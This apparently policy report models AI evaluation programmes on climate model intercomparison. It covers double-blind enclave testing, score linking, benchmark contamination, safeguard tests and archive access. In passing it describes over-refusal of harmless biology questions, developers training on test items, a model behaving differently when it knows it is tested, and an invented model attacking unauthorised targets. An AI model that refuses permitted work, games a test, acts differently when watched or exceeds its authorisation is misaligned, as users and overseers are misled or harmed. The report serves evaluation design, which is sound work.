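MLCommons is building a system to replace AILuminate's prompts continuously. It plans to retire a prompt when results show that it no longer distinguishes between models, that nearly every model passes it, or that it duplicates other prompts. After each change, the system will recalculate how well the set covers 12 categories of hazard, how difficult the prompts are and how varied their language is, then request new prompts to fill any gaps. MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and why, so that outsiders can examine the process without seeing the prompts.

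Replacing items that every model passes with harder ones lowers a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model passes 90 items out of 100, including 40 that every model passes. If the organisers replace those 40 with items like the other 60, of which the model passes 50, its score falls to about 83%. MLCommons intends to hold the overall difficulty steady, which would prevent the fall, but the test would then become too easy as models improve. Organisers who make the test harder need a way to convert scores between the old and new versions.

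### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners showed that an outside body can test a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Until then, either the evaluators had to risk sending their prompts to the company, or the company had to risk handing over its weights, which it almost never does.

The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read it. The processor also signs a hash of the software in the enclave with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. With this signed statement, called an attestation, outsiders can check which software is running before they send anything. Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

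1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and compares it with the software it expects.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practise on.
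5. Each side uploads its real files through an encrypted connection. It may black out the secret parts of its code.
6. Software checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each side reads the rest of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side the two agreed on.

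The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in a family Google released in 2025. In the first of two runs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used AILuminate's reserve prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined, which wrote PySyft, had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

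MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses in its run. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot therefore shows that the method can work, but the public learned nothing from it about the model's safety.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That depends on several things the evaluators could not check:

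- **The chips.** The manufacturers have to keep their secret keys safe, and nobody outside can inspect the lowest layers of their software. *AViD Workshop 2026* also notes that this kind of computing requires trust in the hardware's designer and manufacturer.
- **Google's cloud.** An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. Here the cloud company was also the model's developer, and its own services signed and verified the attestation.
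- **Hidden code.** Rewriting the model's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so the partners could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **The operating system.** Its source code is open, but outsiders cannot rebuild the exact version that Google ran and confirm that the two match.

Running the enclave on a rival's cloud would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though a developer might not want to put its weights there.

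Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort. Trask and colleagues want to standardise the process until it needs almost no human work, and to extend it from a single graphics processor to the large clusters that frontier models need. A core battery would need both improvements, and the simulated computers and tools for its agent tasks would also have to run inside the enclave. Until that is practical, organisers could use the method only for the quarterly runs of short prompts, such as the factual questions, and keep the other tests private by contract.

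Double-blind testing does nothing about saturation. A test that nobody has leaked can still become too easy.

### Converting scores from one set of items to another

Suppose organisers replace a set of tasks with a harder one. They run an existing model, the reference model, on both sets under the same conditions, and it scores 80% on the old set and 50% on the new one. A new model takes only the new set and scores 70%. The organisers then need to estimate what the new model would have scored on the old set.

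Adding the 30-point difference gives 100%, and for a model that scored 80% on the new set it would give an impossible 110%. Percentages bunch up near the ends of the scale, where even a large improvement can add only a few points. Statisticians avoid this by converting them to logits. The logit of a score *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, because success and failure are equally likely. The calculation then has three steps:

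1. The reference model's logit is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 on the old set and 0 on the new one, so the new set is about 1.39 logits harder.
2. The new model's logit on the new set is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.
3. Its expected logit on the old set is 0.85 + 1.39 ≈ 2.23, which corresponds to a score of about 90%.

The answer depends on two strong assumptions. Both sets must measure the same ability, so that the new one is harder by the same amount for every model, and the reference model must not have changed between the two runs. If its developer has quietly updated it, the organisers will mistake a change in the model for a change in the test.

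The reference model's score on the old set also has to be genuine. If leaked items had raised it from 70% to 80%, the new set would really be only 0.85 logits harder, and the new model's expected score on the old set would be 84%.

A further assumption is that both sets separate weak and strong models equally sharply. Suppose the new set separates them twice as sharply, so that a given improvement in ability raises the logit twice as much. The new model's lead of 0.85 logits on the new set would then correspond to only 0.42 on the old one, and its expected score there would be 86%. The organisers cannot detect this with one reference model, because they need to compare the gap between two models on each set.

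Several reference models can also expose an unusual result. Suppose three models take both sets:

| Reference model | Old set | New set | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 1.39 |
| B | 65% | 32% | 1.37 |
| C | 90% | 50% | 2.20 |

The scores of A and B fell by nearly the same amount. C's score fell much further, perhaps because C had memorised some of the old items or because the new set requires a skill it lacks. If organisers had used only C, they would have predicted that the new model would score 95% on the old set.

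The 1.39 logits from model A are also subject to chance. With 400 tasks in each set and one attempt per task, the standard error is about 0.16 logits. A 95% interval for the new model's expected score would run from about 87% to 93%, before counting the uncertainty in its own 70%. If the organisers make a new link every quarter, each with different reference models, the errors accumulate. After 12 links the standard error would be about 0.55 logits, enough to raise a score from 50% to 63%.

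Using the same reference model throughout would stop this accumulation, but that model would eventually fail almost all of the tests as they got harder. Organisers should replace reference models gradually, keeping some for several rounds. Open-weight models are good candidates because anyone can keep an exact copy, while a company may withdraw or alter a model that runs only on its own servers.

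### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same idea to compare models that have taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible model–benchmark combinations were missing, but the method can still place all the models on one scale if enough of them have taken several of the same tests. For example, a model that took tests 1 and 2 links those tests, and another that took tests 2 and 3 links test 3 to both.

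The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, estimates three numbers together: each model's capability *C*, each benchmark's difficulty *D*, and each benchmark's slope *α*, which is how sharply it separates models. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does:

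| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability within that narrower range, while WeirdML stays informative over a wider one.

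Scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's capability, so the index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think they overestimated it because few models did well on those tests. When Epoch AI adds data, it recalculates everything, so a model's index can shift slightly even if its own results have not changed. An AI archive that did this should keep each published version of its scale so that readers can reproduce old comparisons.

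The method's biggest simplification is to describe everything a model can do with one number. Some Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The predictions were still fairly accurate overall, explaining on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

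A core battery should have a separate scale for each of its tests, because a combined number would hide that a model is both very capable and badly behaved. Tests of misbehaviour would also need reference models that still misbehave sometimes, since a score of exactly 0% has no logit. Astra, for example, never attacked an unauthorised target in OpenAI's hacking test, so it could not serve as a reference model for that test.

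Two scales that use the same method may still not be comparable if they have too few results in common. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, too few results connect the internal and public data for readers to compare Anthropic's figures directly with Epoch AI's.

CMIP handles its historical simulations more simply. Their inputs change from one phase to the next, so Eyring and colleagues label each simulation with its phase, as in "CMIP5 historical" and "CMIP6 historical", to avoid confusion. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also keeps versions of the Artificial Analysis index separate in his gallery of language models. If a model has no published score on version 5, he enters "N/A" instead of an older score.

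An AI archive should label every score with the edition of the test and never alter the score. Converted scores could appear alongside, with their uncertainty and the names of the reference models. If the conversion differed widely between reference models, as it does between model C and the other two, the archive should show only the labelled scores and start a new series.

### Training towards the test

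Climate scientists also adjust their models to match known results. Every climate model contains quantities that nobody can measure exactly, such as how quickly cloud droplets turn into rain. Modellers tune these values within plausible limits until the simulated climate resembles the real one.

Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues surveyed modelling centres for *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (2017) and found that nearly all of them tuned their models. The most common target was the balance between energy entering and leaving the planet, which centres usually reached by adjusting the models' clouds. They disagreed about whether to tune to the warming of the twentieth century. The paper recommends that centres publish their tuning strategy, including which observations they aimed for and which parameters they changed.

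Disclosure matters because a good match with observations is weaker evidence if the modellers aimed for it. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) describe tuning a German model, MPI-ESM1.2, to match the recorded warming, mainly by changing how its clouds respond to warming. This brought its climate sensitivity down to about 3°C. Readers who know this will not treat the model's match with past warming as independent support for that figure.

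AI developers could disclose similar facts. For example, each core record could state:

- which benchmarks the developer used to choose between versions of the model during training
- whether it trained on the public practice items or on tasks written to resemble the test
- how it searched the training data for test items, and what it found
- how many versions it tested before choosing one to submit, since the best of many may owe its score to luck

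The parallel with climate models is limited. Climate modellers tune a fairly small number of parameters inside a system of physical equations, and a change that improves simulated rainfall in one region may make it worse in another. A language model has billions of weights and can memorise the answer to one question with hardly any effect on its other answers. A developer can also train on test items without knowing it, and so cannot disclose it.

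Climate modellers want to reproduce the observed climate, so tuning a model to it can make the model more useful. An AI test, by contrast, is only a sample of the work people want a model to do. Training on similar tasks may teach a model a real skill, but training on the test items can raise its score without making it better at that work.

Organisers can check for this by comparing practice and official scores. Suppose a benchmark has 12,000 practice items and 12,000 official items of equal difficulty, and a model scores 95% on the practice items and 88% on the official ones. Chance would typically account for a gap of only about 0.4 points, so the developer has almost certainly trained the model on the practice items or very similar material. The check fails if the official items have also leaked, which is a reason to include some reserve items in every round.

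## Admitting optional evaluation projects

A core of five tests leaves out most of what people want to know about AI models, including whether a model's safeguards would stop someone seeking help with a biological weapon. CMIP uses optional projects to address questions outside its own core. It formally endorsed 22 of these projects in its sixth phase and stopped endorsing projects in its seventh.

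### How CMIP6 chose its projects

Before CMIP6, more and more researchers organised their own model comparisons. Eyring and colleagues recall that output formats often didn't match, and that it was hard to tell how the models in one project related to those in another. The panel that runs CMIP decided to endorse projects that accepted common rules.

It issued an open call in April 2014. Reviewers across the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), CMIP's parent body, looked for overlaps and gaps, and the project leaders revised their plans. According to WCRP's *Overview CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs*, the revised applications went out for wider comment in December and the final versions arrived by April 2015. The panel judged them that summer against ten criteria:

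1. The project addresses at least one of CMIP6's main scientific questions.
2. It has a clear link to the DECK and the historical simulation.
3. It follows CMIP's technical standards.
4. Its experiments are well defined, ranked in tiers of priority and useful for comparing several models, and they don't duplicate other CMIP6 experiments.
5. More than one modelling group has already run each top-tier experiment, unless it differs only slightly from an established one.
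6. About eight centres have committed to running the whole top tier and supplying the output needed to answer at least one of the project's questions.
7. The leaders have a plan for analysing all the experiments and any special output they request.
8. They have filled in a standard questionnaire.
9. They will publish a paper on the design in CMIP6's special journal issue.
10. They will consider writing up the results jointly with the modelling groups.

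The tiers let a centre with little computer time run the most important experiments and skip the rest. The trial run matters because a design fault wastes much more work if it is found after ten centres have spent months on the experiment. The minimum was eight centres, but each project the panel endorsed had at least ten that intended to run its top tier.

### Why CMIP7 stopped endorsing projects

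None of the ten criteria limited the total number of projects. CMIP had more than 20, each backed by at least ten centres, so the centres had together signed up for more than 200 sets of top-tier experiments. CMIP tried to help by presenting the projects' requirements together, but Dunne and colleagues write that this created "a perception of a monolithic request".

The IPCC's timetable added to the strain because centres wanted to get all their simulations into its sixth assessment report. Experiments meant for open-ended research therefore had the same deadline as the projections that governments were waiting for. Input data also arrived late. *CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes* (O'Rourke, 2022) reports that this was the most common complaint among 318 respondents, 45% of whom were dissatisfied with the delay.

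The same survey shows why nobody had limited the number of projects. Respondents complained that so many projects were a burden on the centres, but they also suggested new ones. Only 14% were dissatisfied with CMIP's size. However, respondents included people who analyse the output, who benefit from extra experiments without having to run them.

CMIP now asks project leaders to register instead, with no deadline. They provide a summary, the project's stage of development and its scientific and technical contacts. CMIP's *Launch of MIP registration* states that registering "does not provide endorsement". Projects set their own timetables and can still use CMIP's input data, standards and archive. CMIP also gives them written advice, much of which repeats the old criteria. For example, CMIP recommends trying an experiment on at least one model before proposing it to others.

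The Assessment Fast Track, CMIP7's optional list for the next IPCC report, consists of individual experiments taken from the projects. A task team proposed a list in September 2023, consulted the modelling centres and the wider community twice, and made the final selection in March 2024.

Centres seem to like choosing which projects to join. CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) reports that 27 of the 28 centres that responded planned to contribute. Six expected to run experiments from only one of the ten projects on the list, while a few expected to run nearly all of them. Eight wanted the panel to shorten the list and 18 did not, although 11 of those 18 asked for continuing guidance. One centre saw no need for cuts as long as groups could pick experiments without committing to all of them. Another found the Fast Track's status confusing and wanted CMIP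 to define it as a routine service, separate from research.

It is too early to tell whether the new arrangement works better. In mid-2026 the first Fast Track output was still "trickling" into the archive, according to CGIAR Climate Data Hub's *What's next*.

### How exoplanet researchers adapted the template

Researchers who model the climates of planets around other stars have also borrowed from CMIP, and their field is closer in size to frontier AI evaluation. Sohl, Fauchez and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0* that the field has at most 200 people, compared with 48 modelling groups in CMIP. CUISINES, a working group within a NASA research network, supports ten comparison projects.

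It kept CMIP's common data formats and its practice of starting with simple experiments and making the harder ones optional. It still endorses projects, provided they follow five principles: define the question in advance, design for wide participation, set a timetable everyone can meet, produce results scientists can compare with observations, and plan how to store the data.

The biggest change is that CUISINES has no equivalent of the DECK. The models it compares range from one-dimensional calculations that take hours to three-dimensional simulations that take weeks or months, so no single set of experiments would suit them all. Each project has its own small core instead, and CUISINES plans to gather these into a shared collection of benchmarks called BASIL. A common core could therefore come from the projects, whereas CMIP6 asked projects to build on an existing one.

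CUISINES also has a much lower threshold. If fewer than two or three groups can run a specialised experiment, Sohl and colleagues advise project leaders to postpone or drop it. Timetables are flexible because many participants have no funding for the work and fit it around teaching and other research.

Even when the threshold for admission is low, a project still needs to recruit participants early. In 2017 a single modelling group proposed a comparison called PALAEOTRIP and invited others to join. Sohl and colleagues know of no published results from it, and they think the invitation reached too few people. Two other exoplanet comparisons, published in 2014 and 2019, involved members of several groups and did produce results.

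Climate projects that have both fast and slow models can work in stages, running many scenarios on the fast models and then the most interesting ones on the slow models. AI evaluators could do the same, running automated tests first and using the results to choose what to study in trials with human participants, which take far longer.

### Endorsement or registration for AI

The best argument for endorsement in AI is that it would guard against commercial misuse. If anyone could register a project, a company could set one up around tests on which its own model does well and advertise the results under the programme's name. Even if the programme's website said that registration is not endorsement, the company would probably leave that out of its press release. Small developers would also benefit from a panel's advice, since they can't examine 40 projects to find the three worth their time.

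But CMIP6 took more than a year to get from its open call to a decision on which projects to endorse. If an AI panel took that long, the models a project was designed for might no longer be on sale by the time the panel decided. Endorsement would also give developers a reason to lobby the panel, since the panel would decide which of their weaknesses got an official test.

An AI programme should therefore register projects readily but endorse only a few tests. Registration could take a week and require a contact, a written protocol and a check that the project handles dangerous material safely. It should lapse after a year without results, so that the register doesn't fill up with projects like PALAEOTRIP. A panel would then use stricter criteria to choose a short list of individual tests, perhaps five a year, as CMIP7 does with the Fast Track. Only those tests could use the programme's name.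 This limit would deal with the problem that CMIP6's criteria missed, because supporters of a sixth test would have to argue that it was better than one of the five.

The Fast Track serves the IPCC. The nearest equivalent for AI may be the European Commission's AI Office, which needs evidence to enforce the EU's AI Act. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models' biological abilities, announced that the office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. But a regulator's deadline could cause the same rush as the IPCC's. The archive should accept results at any time, and a regulator's report could use whatever was there on a given date.

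### The criteria applied to a project on biological safeguards

A proposal from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, could become an add-on project. Developers increasingly rely on safeguards to keep people from using their models to cause biological harm, but according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them. Among its seven recommendations, the paper recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including how often safeguards block harmless questions. It also recommends that they report how easily people can get round the safeguards, and give separate results for each major version of a product, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.

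Some of the other recommendations concern policy, such as giving vetted scientists wider access, and a test project could not settle them. But researchers have already built tests for part of the proposal. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions. The models should refuse 398 of the questions when ordinary users ask them, and answer the other 144.

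Nobody has submitted an application like the one below. It is an illustration of how the ten criteria might work for AI.

| CMIP6 criterion | Version for AI | Biological safeguards project |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | A question that governments, users or developers need answered | Do safeguards block dangerous requests without blocking research? |
| Link to the core | Uses model configurations that have had a full core run | Can compare its results with the core's jailbreak test |
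| Standards | Uses the shared schema | Adds a field for the type of customer |
| Tiers | Top tier is cheap and automated | Direct questions first, then attempts to get round safeguards, then human trials |
| Prior trial | Two unconnected organisations have tested the same configurations | Not yet met |
| Commitments | Three developers, at least one with no part in the design | Not yet met |
| Analysis plan | Published before any results | Would have to state which comparisons it will make |
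| Questionnaire | Adds questions on dangerous material and conflicts of interest | Needs the strictest review |
| Design paper | Published without the test items | Describes categories only in general terms |
| Joint papers | Developers may comment but have no veto | Independent authors write up the results |

CMIP's minimum of eight committed centres is about one in six of its 48 modelling groups. Eight developers would be four in five of those in BioTIER, and fewer than eight companies are at the very front of the field. A minimum of three is more realistic, because with only two developers, readers could see that the results differed but not which was unusual.

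A climate project depends on centres agreeing to run its experiments, whereas outsiders can test any AI model that is on sale. SecureBio did this for BioTIER and has set up a public tracker of the results. Developers' commitments matter most for what outsiders cannot test, such as unreleased models and versions without safeguards. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), for example, tested 16 combinations of model and harness on biological research tasks, some with a concealed hazard. The companies' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs got far enough for the agent itself to judge the task. To find out whether the agents would have noticed the hazards, evaluators would need runs with the filters off.

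Outside testing is also the only way to cover developers that would never volunteer. One permissive model in BioTIER answered 95% of the questions it should have refused. Strict safeguards on other companies' models do little good while such a model is available, and a project limited to three careful developers that volunteered would miss it.

**Prior trial.** *BioSecBench-Refusal* and BioTIER are different tests, so neither counts as a repeat of the other. A second organisation would have to run the same test, and it would have to do so quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four models again on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first run, with the same questions and grading:

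| Model | Correct refusals, first run | Correct refusals, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In the first run, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter on Google's servers, but in July nearly all of them did, so Google had evidently changed the safeguards around the model. If two organisations had tested Gemini a month apart, they might have concluded that the test was unreliable when in fact the product had changed. Organisations running the same test should do so within the same few days, and the project should repeat it every month.

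The top tier would be cheap enough to run every month. Marshall and colleagues asked each question ten times, for 5,420 answers per model. At OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra and 5,000 tokens per answer, a run would cost about $1,400. Testing four versions of a product every month would cost roughly $65,000 a year.

To save money, a developer might offer to test only one model from each family. CMIP7's planners considered choosing in advance which climate models should run each experiment, but decided against it, partly because related models can behave very differently. NorESM2 and CESM2 have almost the same atmosphere, but one version of NorESM2 has a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C, compared with 5.2°C for CESM2. AI models vary within families too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions in BioTIER, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%.

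**Analysis plan.** The project should always report a model's refusal rate on dangerous questions together with its answer rate on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous questions. Sonnet 4.6 had the most correct refusals of the 52 models but answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, the lowest share. Many of these harmless questions were deliberately close to the boundary with dangerous ones, so the figure does not mean that Sonnet refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that a chatbot open to anyone should not have to meet the same standard as a service for verified scientists. The project should therefore publish both rates for each type of customer and let regulators and companies decide what is acceptable.

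Averages can also hide a gap in one category. Among the four models with the most correct refusals, a single category made up 42–45% of the dangerous questions they answered. Marshall and colleagues reported this without naming the category. An archive could do the same and give the name only to developers, who need it to fix the problem.

The plan also has to state what the results can't show. BioTIER records whether a model gave the requested information but not whether it was correct or would help anyone. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates tests of what a model can do, tests of its safeguards, and studies of how much it improves people's performance. None of the three measures biological risk directly.

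**Dangerous material.** The working group, which includes evaluators from China, the EU, Britain and the United States, is preparing a shared reporting template that the project could adopt. The group could not run the project, because it does not conduct or certify evaluations and its members may discuss only public information. The project would need an organisation that can hold private test items, as SecureBio already does for some of its tests. SecureBio withholds the solutions from developers, reports only summary scores and bars companies from training on the material.

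The archive needs results on each item because they make comparisons between models more precise, and summary scores do not include them. The organisation that holds the items could itself calculate the difference between two models' scores and the standard error of that difference, and send the archive only those two figures.

So few people work on biological evaluations that independent reviewers would be hard to find. SecureBio, for example, created BioTIER, advises NTI's working group and belongs to the same European consortium as GovAI. These links do not make its work unreliable, but a panel of biological evaluation experts would largely be judging colleagues. At least half the reviewers should come from other fields, such as medical trials or computer security.

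On these criteria, the panel would register the project now but keep it off the short list until a second organisation had repeated the test and three developers had signed up.

### When an optional test should join the core

Eyring and colleagues expected that an experiment might move into the DECK once centres routinely ran it while developing new models. The three energy-balance runs that CMIP7 added to the DECK came from an optional CMIP6 project on radiative forcing, the disturbance to the planet's energy balance. During CMIP5, scientists had struggled to explain why models responded differently, partly because nobody had carefully measured the forcing in each one. The runs were admitted because they measure that forcing and so help scientists interpret the other experiments.

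An AI programme could promote a test when it met these conditions, which are again an illustration:

- At least three developers have run it in three quarterly rounds in a row.
- Two independent organisations get the same results within the margin of error.
- It still separates good models from bad ones, and somebody can supply new items.
- It helps explain results on the other core tests.
- It costs no more than an existing core test, and one of those leaves to make room.

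Many biological tests would fail the third condition. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described benchmarks in developers' recent model cards had all quickly become too easy, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. Safeguard tests may last longer. In BioTIER, models' correct refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, a spread wide enough to distinguish between them. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but those questions would still be needed to catch models that refuse too much.

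CMIP can wait for centres to adopt an experiment because they learn something useful about their own models by running it. An AI developer would also learn from running a test, but might prefer not to publish the results. If a test could join the core only after developers had chosen to run it, a test that most of them did badly on might never qualify. The panel should therefore also be able to promote a test to the core once independent evaluators have run it on released models for three rounds, even if no developer has chosen to run it.

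## Running the archive and reading the pooled results

One full run of the illustrative core by a developer would produce five sets of results and 14,630 transcripts, some of which might contain working attacks on computer systems. An archive would have to check this material, label it permanently, decide who may read it and keep it available for years. CMIP has done most of these jobs since the 1990s, but it has much less experience keeping material secret, since almost everything in its archive is open.

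### How CMIP stores and shares its data

Climate centres used to send their output to the programme at Lawrence Livermore on hard drives by post or over the internet, and staff there rewrote it all into a single format. By the end of CMIP3 in 2009, the archive held 39 terabytes, and users had downloaded 12 times that amount. But the hardware sometimes failed, and Durack and colleagues report that the organisers came to see relying on a single system as unsustainable.

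In December 2008, data centres in the United States, Britain and Germany agreed to build the Earth System Grid Federation. It consists of nodes, which are data centres that store files and answer requests. A modelling group publishes its output at a convenient node, other nodes can copy it, and users download it from whichever node serves them best. The federation had 30 active nodes at the peak of interest in CMIP5.

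CMIP6 was far larger. Its first data appeared in May 2018, and by December 2024 groups had published more than 15 petabytes (15,000 terabytes). Over half came from the core experiments and the projections of future climate. The network serves more than 25 petabytes of CMIP6 data, presumably because nodes hold copies of each other's files. When the organisers began planning in 2013, they expected to serve many hundreds of users, perhaps several thousand, without interruption.

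Before opening the archive, the people running the nodes rehearsed with five "data challenges" in the first half of 2018, each testing more of the software with more data. An AI archive could do the same with invented results, including some designed to break the rules.

AI results would take up far less space than CMIP6's. If every agent transcript in the core ran to 2 million tokens, at about four bytes per token, a full run would produce about 14 gigabytes. If ten developers each tested three models every quarter, with and without safeguards, the archive would grow by about 3.4 terabytes a year, which is less than 1/4,000 of the size of CMIP6.

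Most of the money would go on staff. If reviewers read 100 transcripts from each of those 240 runs, at 15 minutes per transcript, they would need 6,000 hours a year, or three to four full-time jobs.

### One submission from upload to citation

Alder Labs, the invented company whose model made unauthorised attacks in 9% of attempts, now has a record written by its harness and has to get it into the archive.

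*Every Eval Ever* already has a program for the first step, called EvalEvalBot. It can check that a submitted record follows the schema and that every file the record mentions is present, and it warns if the record looks like a duplicate. An AI archive could also recalculate the score. For Alder, it would count 27 attacks in the 300 individual results and confirm the 9%. These checks wouldn't catch a company that had tested a different model from the one it named, so someone independent would have to check that separately.

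The archive then gives the record an identifier. *Every Eval Ever* uses a random code for each run rather than a label built from the settings, because contributors often do not know all the settings. Two runs with the same settings can also give different results, and random codes keep both runs visible.

Alder's score and conditions could go online that day, while the transcripts waited for a safety review. CMIP7 also publishes an analysis alongside the data, using a new tool called the Rapid Evaluation Framework. As simulations arrive, the tool compares them with observations and produces a standard set of charts and measures. Centres can run it on their own output before publishing to check for mistakes.

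The AI equivalent would be an automatic results page. Alder's page would show the attack rate with its 95% interval, about 5% to 13%, next to the result of the paired run in which the model knew it was being tested. It would also show results for the company's previous model. Because the same program would make every page, developers could not pick the most favourable chart. The weakness of a standard page is that most people will never look at anything else, so the organisers should rarely change its contents and should explain any change.

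**Corrections.** Suppose Alder discovers in April that a network fault spoiled 20 of its attempts. It reruns them, and the rate rises from 9% to 10%. If the archive overwrote the old record, anyone who had quoted 9% would seem to have made a mistake. *Every Eval Ever* does not allow changes to records it has accepted, and handles errors through separate corrections and retractions. Alder would therefore submit a new record that names the old one and explains the change, and the old one would stay online with a link to its replacement. Such corrections would be routine, like the one OpenAI made to its HealthBench figures for GPT-6 Astra.

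The rule that archived files never change needs one exception. If reviewers miss a dangerous passage, such as an explanation of how to attack a water system, the archive must be able to remove it. It could delete the text but keep the score, the hash of the original file and a note of when and why it acted, so that nobody could use a safety removal to hide a bad result.

**Conflicting results.** *Every Eval Ever* keeps two very different MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B as valid records, and readers can find the likely reason for the gap in the details of the two runs. An AI core should do the same when a developer and an outside evaluator disagree. Marketing departments will quote the higher score, so the results page should show all the comparable scores together. The archive's terms should require anyone who quotes one of them to link to that page.

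By May 2026, *Every Eval Ever* had more than 200,000 results from over a hundred contributions. It divides the work among contributors, community reviewers and core maintainers, and the maintainers make the final decision in disputes. This arrangement is sensible for a volunteer project that mostly collects published figures, but it would be harder to sustain if a company could lose a government contract over a result. A core archive would need an appeals panel with no ties to the developers, and the disputed record should stay online, marked as disputed, while the panel decides.

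**Citation.** When groups published their datasets, CMIP6 issued a DOI, a permanent reference of the kind journals use. Researchers can cite the data itself, so modelling centres get some of the credit that would otherwise go only to those who analyse it. AI companies probably care little about academic citations, but the academics and nonprofits who write the tests do care about them. *Every Eval Ever* offers significant contributors co-authorship for the same reason.

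CMIP6 also requested too many variables. Of the 2,062 requested, 562 were supplied by two modelling groups or fewer, and 185 were supplied by none. Durack and colleagues suggest identifying such variables in advance and dropping them, because a comparison between two groups has limited value and the few groups that comply do a lot of extra work. An AI archive could review its required fields once a year and drop any that no analyst had used.

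### Who may see what

Dunne and colleagues point out that because CMIP's output is public, researchers can explore ideas without designing and running their own simulations. Open transcripts would help AI researchers in the same way. But a transcript may contain hazardous instructions, test items that the organisers want to reuse, or details of a company's safeguards.

Three levels of access would handle most of this. They are an illustration.

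| Level | Who has access | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Scores, conditions, corrections, and pass or fail for each numbered item |
| Controlled | Vetted researchers | Transcripts without serious hazards, including current test items |
| Restricted | Government institutes and inspectors they appoint | Hazardous transcripts, system prompts, details of safeguards |

The pass-or-fail list belongs at the open level because readers need it to compare two models on the same tasks, and it reveals little about those tasks if items are identified only by number. For the most sensitive biological tests, however, the archive would hold only summary comparisons.

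Researchers at the controlled level would run their analysis on the archive's own computers. They could take away results but could not download transcripts in bulk. Developers would probably insist on this, since a rival could train its models on the transcripts. Nobody employed by a developer should have access to another company's material, and the archive should log every file that a researcher opens.

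Once the organisers retire an edition of a test, its items no longer need protection, so the archive could make that edition's transcripts public, except for the hazardous ones.

The developer should not decide alone what counts as hazardous, because it could apply the label to anything embarrassing. A government institute could decide instead, and the archive could publish how many transcripts from each run are at each level. If most companies had 5% of their hacking transcripts in the restricted level and one company had 60%, readers would know to ask why.

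Distrust between developers' countries is a further problem for the restricted level. A Chinese company is unlikely to send records of its models' hacking to Washington, or an American company to Beijing. CMIP's network suggests a partial solution. Its nodes are in different countries, but users can search them together. An AI archive could likewise have one public catalogue and keep each restricted file at an institute that the file's developer accepts. The catalogue would list a hash of every file, so an institute could not alter a file unnoticed. Outsiders would still have to trust that each institute had applied the same standards.

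### Who should run it and who should pay

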